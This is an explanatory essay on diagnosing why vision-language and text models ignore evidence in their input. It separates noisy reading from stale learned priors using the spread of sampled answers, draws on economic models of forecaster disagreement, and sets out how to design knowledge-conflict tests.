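# Using Disagreement Across Samples and Models to Diagnose Why a Model Ignores Evidence

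## Two ways a model can fail to use evidence

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a blue banana and asked its colour, the model will sometimes answer "yellow". Text-only language models fail in a similar way. For example, a model given a report that a company has appointed a new chief executive may still name the old one.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) gives two main explanations for why a model calls a blue banana yellow. The part of the model that processes the image may have failed to register the blue, so the model fell back on the usual colour of bananas. Or it may have registered the blue, but the association between bananas and yellow, learned in training, outweighed it when the model produced its answer. The paper's experiments on ten open models favour the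 second explanation. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "perception failure" and "utilization failure". It also explains that an ordinary test score cannot separate the two, because a model can only use what it has perceived, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either stage.

A model asked the same question twenty times may give several different answers, and two models may disagree with each other. If misreading the evidence leads to varied answers while an old belief keeps producing the same one, the amount of disagreement would help identify the cause without access to the model's internals.

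### How a model arrives at an answer

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Training rewards accurate prediction of text, and in the process the weights come to encode facts, such as who governs a state. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge and contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which is supplied in the input when the model is used.

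A document reaches the model as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an image, in the usual design described by Li and colleagues, a vision encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, a smaller component called a projector translates these into the format of text tokens, and the language model processes the image and question as one sequence. Fine detail can be lost because encoders tend to discard textures and small objects. The model then uses both its weights and the evidence in a single computation, and the answer doesn't show which of them it came from.

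The answer itself involves chance. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. One complete answer drawn in this way is a sample. Suppose that "yellow" scores two points more than "blue" and that every other word has a negligible probability. The program then draws "yellow" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 2 and 98% at 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, it draws "yellow" virtually every time. Temperature changes how often "blue" appears, but "yellow" remains the more likely word.

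A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no new training data (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model with a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who held the office at the cutoff, although Josh Shapiro had since replaced him. A model can give an outdated answer even when the newer fact is in its training data. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that can be shown to produce the newer officeholder's name but give the earlier one by default, because text written over many years contains both.

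Finally, training is partly random, because the weights start from random values and the training examples usually arrive in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Two training runs on the same data with different seeds produce versions of the model that have different weights and sometimes give different answers.

### Defining the two causes

The learned answer is the one a model gives when it sees the question without the evidence, and the evidence answer is the one the evidence supports. For the banana, these are "yellow" and "blue".

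In noisy reading, the model fails to extract the right content from the evidence. The error may vary between tries, as when a model reads the height of a blurred bar as 41, then 47, then 44. It may also repeat, because every try uses the same weights and input. For example, a model can read a smudged 3 as an 8 each time.

A stale prior is an outdated belief from training that still drives the model's answer after it has received the evidence. The belief that a former officeholder holds the office fits this definition exactly. The banana example fits less well, because bananas in general remain yellow and the belief is wrong only for this one. But image experiments rely heavily on such exceptions, and in them belief competes with evidence in the same way.

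Published measures do not always keep the two causes apart. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test built on conflicting biomedical documents, defines "over-reliance on parametric knowledge" as the share of initially wrong answers that are still wrong once the model has a correct document:

$$P_{\mathrm{OR}} = \frac{N(\text{wrong without document and wrong with it})}{N(\text{wrong without document})}$$

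A model that misread the document would raise this number too, as would a model that exchanged one wrong answer for another.

Both causes can also contribute to a single answer. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot. They blurred the images or added visual noise in graded steps, and measured each model's prior as its preference for the expected answer without an image. In ten of eleven open models, a clearer image and a weaker prior each raised the odds of an answer that matched the image, and the two effects were additive, with no detectable interaction. Clarity also affected the answers of three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. *DO-Bench* (2026), which strengthens misleading text in the prompt and crops the image closer to the object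 in question, also reports roughly separable effects. These are only tendencies, since clarity and prior strength together explained just 3 to 10% of the variation in outcomes in Vankadaru and DuTell's data.

Blur makes "parrot" more likely, so a poor reading can produce the same answer as a strong belief, which makes diagnosis harder. Relying on expectation when the picture is bad is not always a mistake. An ideal observer, the statistical benchmark for such cases, weights each source of information by its reliability. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports experiments on six vision-language models and two robot-control models, which shifted weight between conflicting cues in the right direction but at only 11 to 82% of the ideal rate. "Yellow" in response to a sharp photograph is therefore much better evidence of an overriding prior than "yellow"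 in response to a blurred one.

Training can even bias how a model reads the evidence. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) examines 474 wrong outputs of PARSeq, a system that reads lettering in photographs. The most common error was to replace an unfamiliar sequence of letters with the nearest English word from the training set. Under the definitions above, this is noisy reading because it doesn't involve an outdated belief about the world. However, the error comes from a prior and may well recur across samples.

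### Three look-alikes

Some answers that seem to ignore the evidence have neither cause. Instead, the evidence may not settle the question. A photograph taken under blue light does not establish that the banana in it is blue, and a 2021 report that names a minister does not establish who holds the post today. In that case, a model is right to answer with a later name from memory.

In the extreme case, the input contains no evidence. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. Wired attributed the wrong answer to the knowledge cutoff. CJR reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question two days after the raid and got a correct answer, because this time ChatGPT searched the web. CJR argues that a cutoff should have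 produced outdated answers consistently, so the more likely fault was an inconsistent decision about when to search. News coverage had grown between the two tests, so the comparison is not clean, but it still shows why a tester should first confirm that the evidence reached the model.

A model may also be right to reject evidence, because the evidence is false. *HealthContradict* treats it as a failure in its own right when a model answers correctly from memory, then changes its answer after receiving an incorrect document. In a log of answers, a model that correctly keeps its answer looks the same as a model with a stale prior, because both contradict the document. Telling them apart requires independent knowledge of the truth. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saw a model wrongly reject true evidence, as Storyboard18 reported. Google's Gemini 3, running without its search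 tool, would not accept the current date. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it called them fabricated. The model could probably read the material, because it responded to what the material showed and disputed its authenticity.

The last failure that can be mistaken for ignoring evidence is faulty reasoning after a correct reading. A model may read every number on a chart accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion. *DataVista* (2026), a test of how well models understand videos that present data, attributes 47.5% of 120 wrong answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro to perception, 42.5% to reasoning and 10% to misunderstood instructions. Pure arithmetic accounted for under 1%. Most of the reasoning errors were in judging evidence, and these could easily be mistaken for a model ignoring what it saw. *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry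 problems, isolates reasoning errors by replacing the image with a correct written description, so any remaining failures cannot come from misreading the image.

### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. Self-consistency, a popular way to improve answers, means sampling many answers and taking the most common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this can work even for a model that is usually wrong, because the correct answer still gets the most votes if correct answers agree with each other and wrong ones differ. Suppose a model reads a chart correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong values 10% of the time. A vote over 25 samples returns the correct value more than nine times in ten.

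Now suppose the model has read a document without difficulty, but an old belief leads it to name the former officeholder in 70% of samples. It gives the document's answer in the other 30%, so a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 25 samples is right less than 2% of the time. Althoubi (2026) writes in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that a vote can discard wrong answers when they are spread across many values, but confirms them when they concentrate on one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) states that voting reduces variance but not bias. Voting also can't correct a misreading that repeats in every sample.

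*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of 198 graduate-level science questions for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, even though average accuracy rose slightly for both. The experiment drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. The questions came without any document or image, so the result shows that voting can do harm when the leading answer is wrong, but it doesn't show harm from stale priors in particular.

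Weakening a model's priors, conversely, does not fix errors in perception. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) finds that interference from language priors does not diminish as models grow, and proposes further training on rare but real scenarios to weaken those priors. This may help a model recognize that a banana is blue, but it seems unlikely to help with a dense engineering chart, where the model has no strong prior about the value at a given point. Models that score 80 to 90% on earlier chart tests score below 50% on *Chartography* (2026), which uses professional charts. Their errors on this test often arise at the visual steps, such as judging a position against its axis, while the reasoning that follows is usually sound. A clearer image or a better encoder would address such errors.

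There is some direct evidence that matching the remedy to the cause improves accuracy. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between failing to recognise what an image shows and lacking or failing to recall a fact about it. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure before the model answers, then applied the corresponding repair, such as restoring the image or supplying the fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. They present this as a proof of concept, and they created the degraded images themselves.

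### Four things that can be varied

A tester can produce disagreement by changing one of four things. What a difference in answers can mean depends on what stayed the same.

| What varies | How to vary it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw | Ask the same question repeatedly at a temperature above zero | The weights and the input |
| The input | Reword the question, sharpen or blur the image, change the fact in the document, or remove the evidence | The weights |
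| The seed | Train the model again with a different seed | The training data, the training method and the input |
| The training data | Compare models trained on different data or up to different dates | The input and, in a careful comparison, the architecture and training method |

Anyone who can query a model can sample it repeatedly or alter its inputs. Comparing seeds requires several trained copies, which few people outside the developer can obtain for a large model. Sampling randomness also affects the three comparisons other than repeated sampling unless the tester sets the temperature to zero, so a single answer from each version is weak evidence of whether the versions differ.

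Althoubi's study illustrates the value of changing one variable while holding the others fixed. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer tend to differ from other models in training data, training method and size, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning. Althoubi therefore compared Qwen3 with itself, using a prompt setting that switches its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of training data this cleanly, because models from different developers usually also differ in architecture and training method. When one model names the old officeholder and another names the new one, a difference in cutoff dates is only one of several possible explanations.

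## What each cause predicts about the spread of answers

In the 2000s, economists asked a similar question about human forecasters. When something pushes inflation up, such as a jump in the price of oil, the average forecast also rises, but by less than it should. Perhaps some forecasters haven't caught up with the news. Or perhaps they all follow the news but learn about the economy only imprecisely from it, and so revise their forecasts cautiously. The average forecast lags in both cases, but the two explanations predict different amounts of disagreement between forecasters, so measuring that disagreement might show which one is right.

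### Sticky and noisy information

Economists call late updating "sticky information" and imprecise observation "noisy information". Coibion and Gorodnichenko derived the consequences of each in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008).

In the sticky model, people update only now and then, but when they do, they learn everything there is to know. Suppose everyone forecasts inflation of zero, and a shock then raises it by $d$. A share $L$ of people have not yet updated and still forecast zero, while the rest forecast $d$. The average forecast is $(1-L)d$, which is too low by $Ld$. The variance of the forecasts is the average squared distance from that mean:

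$$L\,[0-(1-L)d]^2+(1-L)\,[d-(1-L)d]^2 = L(1-L)d^2$$

Doubling the shock therefore quadruples the variance. Disagreement is greatest when half the people have updated, and it disappears when all or none of them have. If each person has a 75% chance of not updating each quarter, which means one update a year on average, $L$ is 0.75 in the quarter of the shock and 0.56 in the next. The variance starts at $0.19d^2$, rises to about $0.25d^2$ a quarter later and falls to $0.09d^2$ seven quarters after the shock.

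In the noisy model, everyone looks at the economy in every period, but each person sees the true value plus a personal error. A rational forecaster then moves part of the way from the old forecast towards the new signal:

$$\text{new forecast} = \text{old forecast} + G\,(\text{signal} - \text{old forecast})$$

The weight $G$ lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the signal is reliable compared with the old forecast. A shock of size $d$ raises everyone's signal by $d$ and so raises everyone's forecast by $Gd$. All the forecasts move together, and the gaps between them stay the same. If $s$ is the variance of the personal errors, the variance of the forecasts evolves as follows:

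$$V_{\text{new}} = (1-G)^2\,V_{\text{old}} + G^2 s$$

The shock does not appear in this equation, so disagreement does not respond to it. The average forecast still lags, by $(1-G)d$ after one update and, if the shock is permanent, by $(1-G)^n d$ after $n$ updates.

Under sticky information, forecasts catch up at the same rate after every kind of shock, because the rate depends only on how often people update. Under noisy information, forecasts can catch up sooner after the shocks that matter most, because people can pay more attention to them.

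### What the surveys show

Coibion and Gorodnichenko tested these predictions on three American surveys of inflation forecasts, one of consumers and two of professionals. They measured how forecasts responded to separately identified shocks to technology, oil prices and monetary policy. After technology and oil shocks, average forecasts lagged behind inflation, and the error took six months to a year to shrink by half.

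The noisy model predicts that disagreement won't rise after a shock, and it mostly didn't. The three shocks and three surveys gave nine comparisons, and in five of them the data ruled out the rise that the sticky model predicts. The main exception was a lasting rise in disagreement among consumers after oil shocks. The evidence on speed favored the sticky model, because errors faded at similar rates after all three shocks, even though technology shocks accounted for roughly 25 to 35% of the variance of inflation and monetary policy shocks for no more than 5%. Coibion and Gorodnichenko nevertheless concluded from the results on disagreement that noisy information described the surveys better overall. Their simulations show that the method can't measure responses precisely when a shock explains less than 5% of the variance, so the lack of a response to monetary policy shocks is weak evidence.

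Hur and Kim (2015), in *Information Rigidities in Survey Data*, reached the opposite conclusion. They avoided identifying shocks and used revisions, the changes in the average forecast from one survey to the next. If a share $\gamma$ of forecasters does not update in a given quarter, the sticky model implies that

$$E - F_{\text{new}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}})$$

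where $E$ is the forecast of a fully informed person and $F$ is the average forecast. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, informed forecasters are three times as far ahead of the average as the average has just moved. A large revision should therefore come with large disagreement. In the noisy model that Hur and Kim use for comparison, revisions play no part in disagreement.

They tested this on quarterly forecasts by American professionals from 1969 to 2015, covering six economic variables at four horizons. After accounting for past disagreement, they found that larger revisions came with significantly more disagreement in 21 of the 24 combinations of variable and horizon. A second survey showed the same pattern for five of six variables, though with weaker statistical support for some.

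Part of the conflict may come from how each test measures news. When two shocks push inflation in opposite directions in the same quarter, they largely cancel out, so the combined news is small and the sticky model predicts only a small rise in disagreement. Hur and Kim argue that a test that isolates one of these shocks overstates the news, shows little response and so understates the effect. But their own result doesn't rule out noisy information either. Coibion and Gorodnichenko acknowledge that disagreement can rise under noisy information if the shock makes the signals noisier, and large revisions may well occur when the economy is harder to read. Hur and Kim also accept that forecasters may update rarely and receive noisy information when they do.

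Other surveys suggest that neither model is enough alone. Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers (2003), in *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations*, found that disagreement moves with the size of changes in inflation, and argued for sticky information. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2018), in *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates*, studied about 75 professionals who could revise their forecasts on Bloomberg terminals at any time. Only 40 to 50% did so in a typical month, which fits sticky information. However, those who updated at the same time still disagreed, which the sticky model does not allow. They disagreed even late in the year, when most of the inflation they were forecasting was already known. Giacomini and colleagues propose that forecasters begin with different models of the economy. Andrade, Crump and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental Disagreement*, extended both theories and found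 that either could reproduce average disagreement at short and long horizons. The sticky version better matched how short-term disagreement varied over time, but both versions understated the variation at longer horizons.

### From forecasters to a model's answers

Old information makes a crowd disagree because some people have updated and others have not. Repeated samples from one language model all share the same learned belief, so if that belief is outdated, the answers should agree with each other. A group of models with different knowledge cutoffs is more like the crowd, because some were trained before a fact changed and others after.

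The noisy model carries over to repeated samples more directly. Suppose the question has a numerical answer. Let $m$ be the learned answer and $x$ the evidence answer, and let the model read the evidence as $x+v$, where $v$ is a reading error that averages zero and has variance $s$. The model gives the evidence a weight of $G$, so its answer is

$$a = m + G\,(x + v - m)$$

Only $v$ changes between samples. The answer moves away from the learned value $m$ by $G(x-m)$ on average, and its variance is $G^2 s$. The term $(1-G)^2 V_{\text{old}}$ is zero because all samples start from the same $m$, whereas human forecasters start from different old forecasts.

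*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) includes a weighted average of this kind among its candidate descriptions of how language models estimate quantities. A version in which the prior changes from trial to trial best described one set of GPT-5 Mini's answers. A tester who wants $m$ to stay fixed should therefore start a new conversation for every sample.

If the model weights memory and evidence optimally, as an ideal observer would, $G$ depends on $s$ and on the prior variance $p$, which is small when the model holds its learned belief firmly:

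$$G = \frac{p}{p+s}$$

A model can therefore give the evidence little weight because it holds a firm belief (small $p$) or because it reads the evidence poorly (large $s$). Suppose a model has learned that a country's unemployment rate is 4.0%, and a chart in the input shows 5.1%. The table gives three combinations of belief and reading.

| Case | Prior variance $p$ | Reading variance $s$ | Weight $G$ | Mean answer | Variance of answers | Standard deviation divided by $G$ |
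|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak belief, blurred chart | 1 | 10 | 1/11 | 4.1% | 0.083 | 3.2 |
| Firm belief, clear chart | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1/11 | 4.1% | 0.00083 | 0.32 |
| Weak belief, clear chart | 1 | 0.1 | 10/11 | 5.0% | 0.083 | 0.32 |

The model moves only a tenth of a point towards the evidence, on average, whether it has a weak belief and a blurred chart or a firm belief and a clear chart. The average answer is the same in both cases, but the spread can be used to separate noisy reading from a stale prior, because the variance is a hundred times larger when the chart is blurred. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 92% of answers round to 4.1% with a firm belief and a clear chart, compared with only about 14% with a weak belief and a blurred chart.

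However, spread alone does not identify the cause, or even show whether the model used the evidence. When the model's belief is weak, its answers have the same variance, 0.083, with the blurred chart as with the clear one. But it almost ignores the blurred chart, giving 4.1% on average, and almost fully accepts the clear one, giving 5.0%.

More reading noise makes the readings vary more, but it also leads the model to give them less weight. For a fixed belief, the variance of the answers therefore rises with $s$ until $s$ equals $p$, and then falls. If the chart is so poor that $s$ is 1,000 while $p$ is still 1, the variance is about 0.001. The answers are then nearly as uniform as those of a model with a firm belief, although this model can barely read the chart.

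Using the mean and the spread together solves much of the problem. The tester knows $m$ and $x$, so the movement of the mean gives $G$:

$$G = \frac{\text{mean answer} - m}{x - m}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{variance of answers}}{G^2}$$

Dividing the standard deviation of the answers by $G$ gives the typical size of a reading error, shown in the last column of the table. It is 3.2 percentage points for the blurred chart and 0.32 for the clear one, however strong the belief is.

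This calculation fails when $G$ is close to zero. With $s$ at 1,000, the mean moves by only 0.0011 points, while its standard error after 100 samples is about 0.003, nearly three times as large. If a model gives its learned answer every time, its answers can't be used to estimate $s$. The model may hold that answer too strongly for any evidence to change it, or it may have received an illegible image and answered from memory.

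### Assumptions that can fail

The formulas assume that the model makes a new reading error in every sample, but some misreadings repeat. If the model writes out what it sees before answering, its reading can vary. For example, it may record the height of a bar as 5.1 in one sample and 5.7 in another. But an error in the encoded image will recur, because the encoded image is the same for every sample.

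Suppose the blurred chart's reading variance of 10 consists of 9.9 from errors that differ between charts but repeat for any one chart, and 0.1 from errors that change with each sample. The variance of the answers for one chart is then $0.1/121$, or 0.00083, the same as for a firm belief and a clear chart. A misreading repeated across samples can therefore look like a stale prior. It also shifts the mean answer, which distorts the estimate of $G$. A tester can expose some of these errors by altering the image slightly, or by using many charts and checking whether the mean answer errs in a different direction on each.

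Sampling also adds randomness unrelated to reading. The equation assumes that each answer is the model's best estimate, but sampling at a temperature of 1 draws from the model's full distribution of answers. If that distribution matched the model's uncertainty after reading the chart, sampling would add $p(1-G)$ to the variance. This is 0.91 for the weak belief and blurred chart, far more than the 0.083 from reading errors, but only 0.009 for the firm belief and clear chart. The hundredfold difference would remain, but dividing by $G$ would overstate the reading error. Sampling answers to the question without the evidence provides a baseline, because any spread there cannot come from misreading.

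The noise must also be independent of the size of the conflict between $m$ and $x$. Coibion and Gorodnichenko relax this condition when they allow a shock to make signals noisier. The condition can also fail for AI systems, because unexpected content may be harder to read, as unfamiliar letter sequences were for PARSeq. If reading variance grows with the square of the conflict, noisy reading can also make the spread of answers grow with the conflict, so a growing spread would no longer indicate a mixture of updated and outdated answers.

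The weight may change with the size of the conflict. A model might accept a chart that differs from its belief by one point, but dismiss one that differs by ten as a mistake or a fake. So a value of $G$ measured at one size of conflict may not apply at another.

A single model may also switch between memory and evidence instead of averaging them. If 10 out of every 11 samples give 4.0% and the other gives 5.1%, the mean is again 4.1%, and the variance is

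$$\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{1}{11}\times 1.1^2 = 0.10$$

This is the sticky-information formula applied to the samples of one model. The learned answer dominates, yet the variance is slightly higher than with the blurred chart. A histogram would distinguish switching from noisy reading, because switching produces two spikes with nothing between them, while noisy reading produces a single hump. A larger conflict would also distinguish them. If the chart showed 6.2%, switching would give a variance of 0.40, while noisy reading would still give 0.083 if $s$ and $G$ stayed the same.

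The tester can estimate the reading noise $s$ by dividing the variance of the answers by $G^2$, whether or not the model weights the evidence optimally. The tester needs to assume optimal weighting only to infer the strength of the belief from $G$. Suppose $p$ is 1 and $s$ is 10, but the model gives the evidence a weight of one half instead of the optimal 1/11. The variance of its answers is 2.5, so the tester correctly calculates that $s$ is 10. If the tester assumes optimal weighting, they will also conclude that $p$ is 10, ten times the true value.

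Models depart from optimal weights. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) repeats a forecasting experiment, first run on people, with Qwen3-32B. The model predicted series of numbers that differed in how long changes lasted. It overreacted to recent values in all six conditions, most strongly when changes were short-lived. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports a similar bias in smaller models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, made largely rational short-term forecasts but showed human-like bias in longer-term ones. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) compares survey data on human forecasts with two theoretical models. In the sticky model, forecasts always under-react and gradually catch up. In the other, people receive noisy signals and overreact to what is new in them.

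### When the answer is a name or a category

Nobody can average two governors, so a question about who holds an office needs a different measure. A simple one is the probability that two randomly chosen samples disagree:

$$D = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of samples that give answer $k$. With only two answers, $D$ equals $2q(1-q)$, which is twice the sticky-information variance when $d = 1$.

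When a question has only two possible answers, such as yes or no, the vote share determines the spread, so the spread adds no information. With numerical answers, by contrast, the mean and variance can change separately. Suppose one model's prior favours "yellow" over "blue" by 1,000 to 1, and a clear photograph favours "blue" by 100 to 1. Combining the two leaves "yellow" ahead by 10 to 1. A second model with a weaker prior of 20 to 1, shown a blurred photograph that favours "blue" by only 2 to 1, ends up with the same odds. At a temperature of 1, both models answer "yellow" in about 91% of samples and have the same $D$, 0.17.

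A diagnosis is easier when a question has more possible answers. Suppose two models each name the current governor in 30% of samples. The first names the former governor in the other 70%, so $D$ is 0.42. The second misreads the name in various ways and gives seven wrong names, each in 10% of samples, so $D$ is 0.84. The models are equally accurate, but the difference in spread suggests different causes, as it did for the weak and firm beliefs about unemployment.

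The content of the wrong answers matters as much as their spread. A model that reads "Shapiro" as "Shapira" in 70% of samples and correctly in the rest also has a $D$ of 0.42, although no outdated belief is involved. The wrong name shows this, because the model gives a different name without the document. "Shapira" is a scattered response, meaning a wrong answer that matches neither the model's learned answer nor the evidence, even if it recurs. The former governor's name would be a stale response, because it repeats the learned answer.

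Once the tester has ruled out faulty reasoning, widely scattered wrong answers are fairly good evidence of noisy reading, because a stale prior is unlikely to produce names that are neither old nor new. Identical stale answers are more ambiguous, because a model that can't read the document may also answer from memory. The tester then needs further tests to separate the two causes, such as changing the name in the document and checking whether the answers change to match.

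### Why sharing old information increases agreement

Agreement between forecasters or models does not guarantee that they are well informed. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, show that agreement can increase as their information gets worse, which the paper calls "stale consensus".

Their main example concerns a quantity that drifts back towards a long-run average after each disturbance, as an unemployment rate might. Two forecasters use the same rule and know the average, but they saw the quantity's exact value at different times. Someone who saw it last month will forecast a number close to that value. Someone who saw it ten years ago can learn little from it and will forecast a number close to the average. Two forecasters with very old information will therefore give nearly the same answer.

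Let $S^2$ be the long-run variance of the quantity, and let $\rho$ be the share of a deviation from the average that remains after one period. A forecaster whose information is $a$ periods old expects the fraction $\rho^a$ of the deviation they saw to remain. The variance of that forecaster's error is

$$u(a) = S^2\,(1-\rho^{2a})$$

The expected squared difference from the forecast of someone whose information is $g$ periods older is

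$$S^2\rho^{2a}\,(1-\rho^{2g}) = u(a+g)-u(a)$$

As $a$ grows, the error variance rises towards $S^2$ and the disagreement falls towards zero. Shrestha and colleagues give an example with $S^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and a gap of two periods. When the newer information is one period old, the two error variances are 0.36 and 0.74, and the expected squared disagreement is 0.38. When it is four periods old, the error variances are 0.83 and 0.93, and the disagreement is 0.10.

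The equation also shows that disagreement measures only how much worse the older forecast is than the newer one, not how good the newer one is. That holds beyond this example, but the decline in disagreement depends on the quantity tending to return to an average. In a random walk, which has no such tendency, a given gap in age produces the same expected disagreement however old the information is.

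Shrestha and colleagues apply the result to systems of several AI agents that retrieve documents or query databases at different times. If the program that coordinates the agents checks only whether they agree, it may treat agreement on outdated information as reliable. They suggest recording when each source was observed and when each agent retrieved it.

Models that share old information can agree on a governor's name, even though a name has no long-run average to return to. If every model in a comparison has a knowledge cutoff before the new governor took office, $L$ in the sticky-information formula is 1 and the predicted disagreement is zero. It is also zero if every model has learned the new name. Outdated knowledge produces disagreement only when the comparison includes some models that have learned the new name and some that have not, so a tester needs to know when the fact changed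 and when each model's training data ends.

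## Setting up the test: questions where memory and evidence disagree

A tester can tell whether a model answered from a document or from memory only when the two give different answers, which is called a knowledge conflict. If a document names Josh Shapiro as governor of Pennsylvania and the model had already learned this, a correct answer doesn't show that it used the document. Researchers have built many sets of knowledge-conflict questions since 2021. In some studies models often ignore the document, and in others they almost always follow it. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers built their questions, so the studies are most useful as a guide to designing a test.

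### Confirming that the evidence settles the question

The first step is to give the question and the document to people, or to other models, and check that they reach the expected answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, had two models answer each question from its document and kept only the questions that both answered as expected. Human reviewers then checked a random sample of those and found no errors. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used a smaller model that judges whether a passage supports a statement. Its judgments were right for 99% of the 200 examples the researchers checked by hand.

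Even unaltered documents need this check. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) marked the words that answered the question in a sample of passages. The marked words matched the official answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of those where they had swapped in a different answer. A model might read the remaining passages correctly and still fail the test.

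### Finding the learned answer

Next, the tester asks the question without the evidence. The tester can't rely on the developer's stated knowledge cutoff instead. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on dated facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. The model kept responding that it knew such facts for seven quarters after its accuracy collapsed. The tester also can't reuse one model's answers for another because, as *ReCon* (2026) points out, different models may answer the same question differently when they have no document.

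Some models have no learned answer for the prompt to contradict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on simple facts that the prompt contradicted. Small models almost never gave a book's true author. For GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, this isn't evidence of careful attention to the prompt, because they couldn't name the author without the contradiction either.

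The learned answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, when models named a former officeholder by default, adding a date to the question ("As of 2021, who was ...") led them to give the newer name in 61 to 81% of cases. Such a question is a poor test of whether a document can override what the model learned, because the model has already learned the newer name.

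Sun and colleagues therefore kept only questions on which the model's belief was stable. Each question had two competing answers, and they asked the model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. A question qualified only if the model accepted one answer and rejected the other every time. Of about 13,700 questions, 6,217 qualified for Qwen2.5-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B.

This filter used greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, so a model that favors Tom Wolf over Josh Shapiro by 55 to 45 gives the same answer as one that favors him by 99 to 1. A tester who plans to measure spread should instead draw repeated samples without the evidence, at the temperature that the main test will use. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) kept a question only if all five of its models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document,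 and 86 of 142 suitable questions passed. Requiring every model to pass leaves fewer questions, but it makes the models easier to compare because they all face the same ones.

Xie and colleagues also checked whether each model's beliefs seemed firm. They had the model write out what it knew about a question, and later gave it that text as evidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about more and less famous subjects, models changed their answers in 2.3 to 16.6% of cases, and the researchers dropped these questions.

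Keeping only the questions on which a model holds a firm belief makes the conflict between memory and evidence clearer, but it also selects the questions on which a stale prior is most likely to override the evidence. The share of stale responses in the filtered set is therefore a poor guide to how often stale priors cause errors in ordinary use.

### Keeping the conflicts and adding controls

The tester keeps the questions where the model's learned answer differs from the answer in the evidence. Most published studies create this difference with a false document that contradicts a correct learned answer, so ignoring the document may be the right response. To test for a stale prior, the tester instead needs a true document that contradicts an outdated learned answer.

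Changes of officeholder are a good source of such questions. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* takes 8,746 changes between 2010 and 2024 from the database Wikidata. Automatic checks confirm that the new holder directly succeeded the old one, that only one person holds the post at a time, and that the old holder served long enough to probably appear in training text. A tester could pair each change with a report announcing it, although recent models will need more recent changes. In tests with images, an altered chart or recolored photograph can replace the report.

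A model may fail conflict questions for reasons unrelated to conflict, so the test also needs controls. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that researchers can separate what a model knows from what it reads by keeping the question fixed and changing only the context. The table lists the main test and four controls, one of which must use a different question.

| Input | Correct response | What it tests |
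|---|---|---|
| The question alone | None required | Whether the model has a learned answer and how consistently it gives it |
| A document that contradicts the learned answer | The evidence answer | Whether the evidence changes the model's answer |
| A document that supports the learned answer | The answer that both support | Whether the length, layout or instructions cause errors without a conflict |
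| A document about an unfamiliar or invented subject | The evidence answer | Whether the model can extract this kind of fact without help from memory |
| A document on an unrelated topic | Depends on the instructions | What the model does when it finds no answer in the document |

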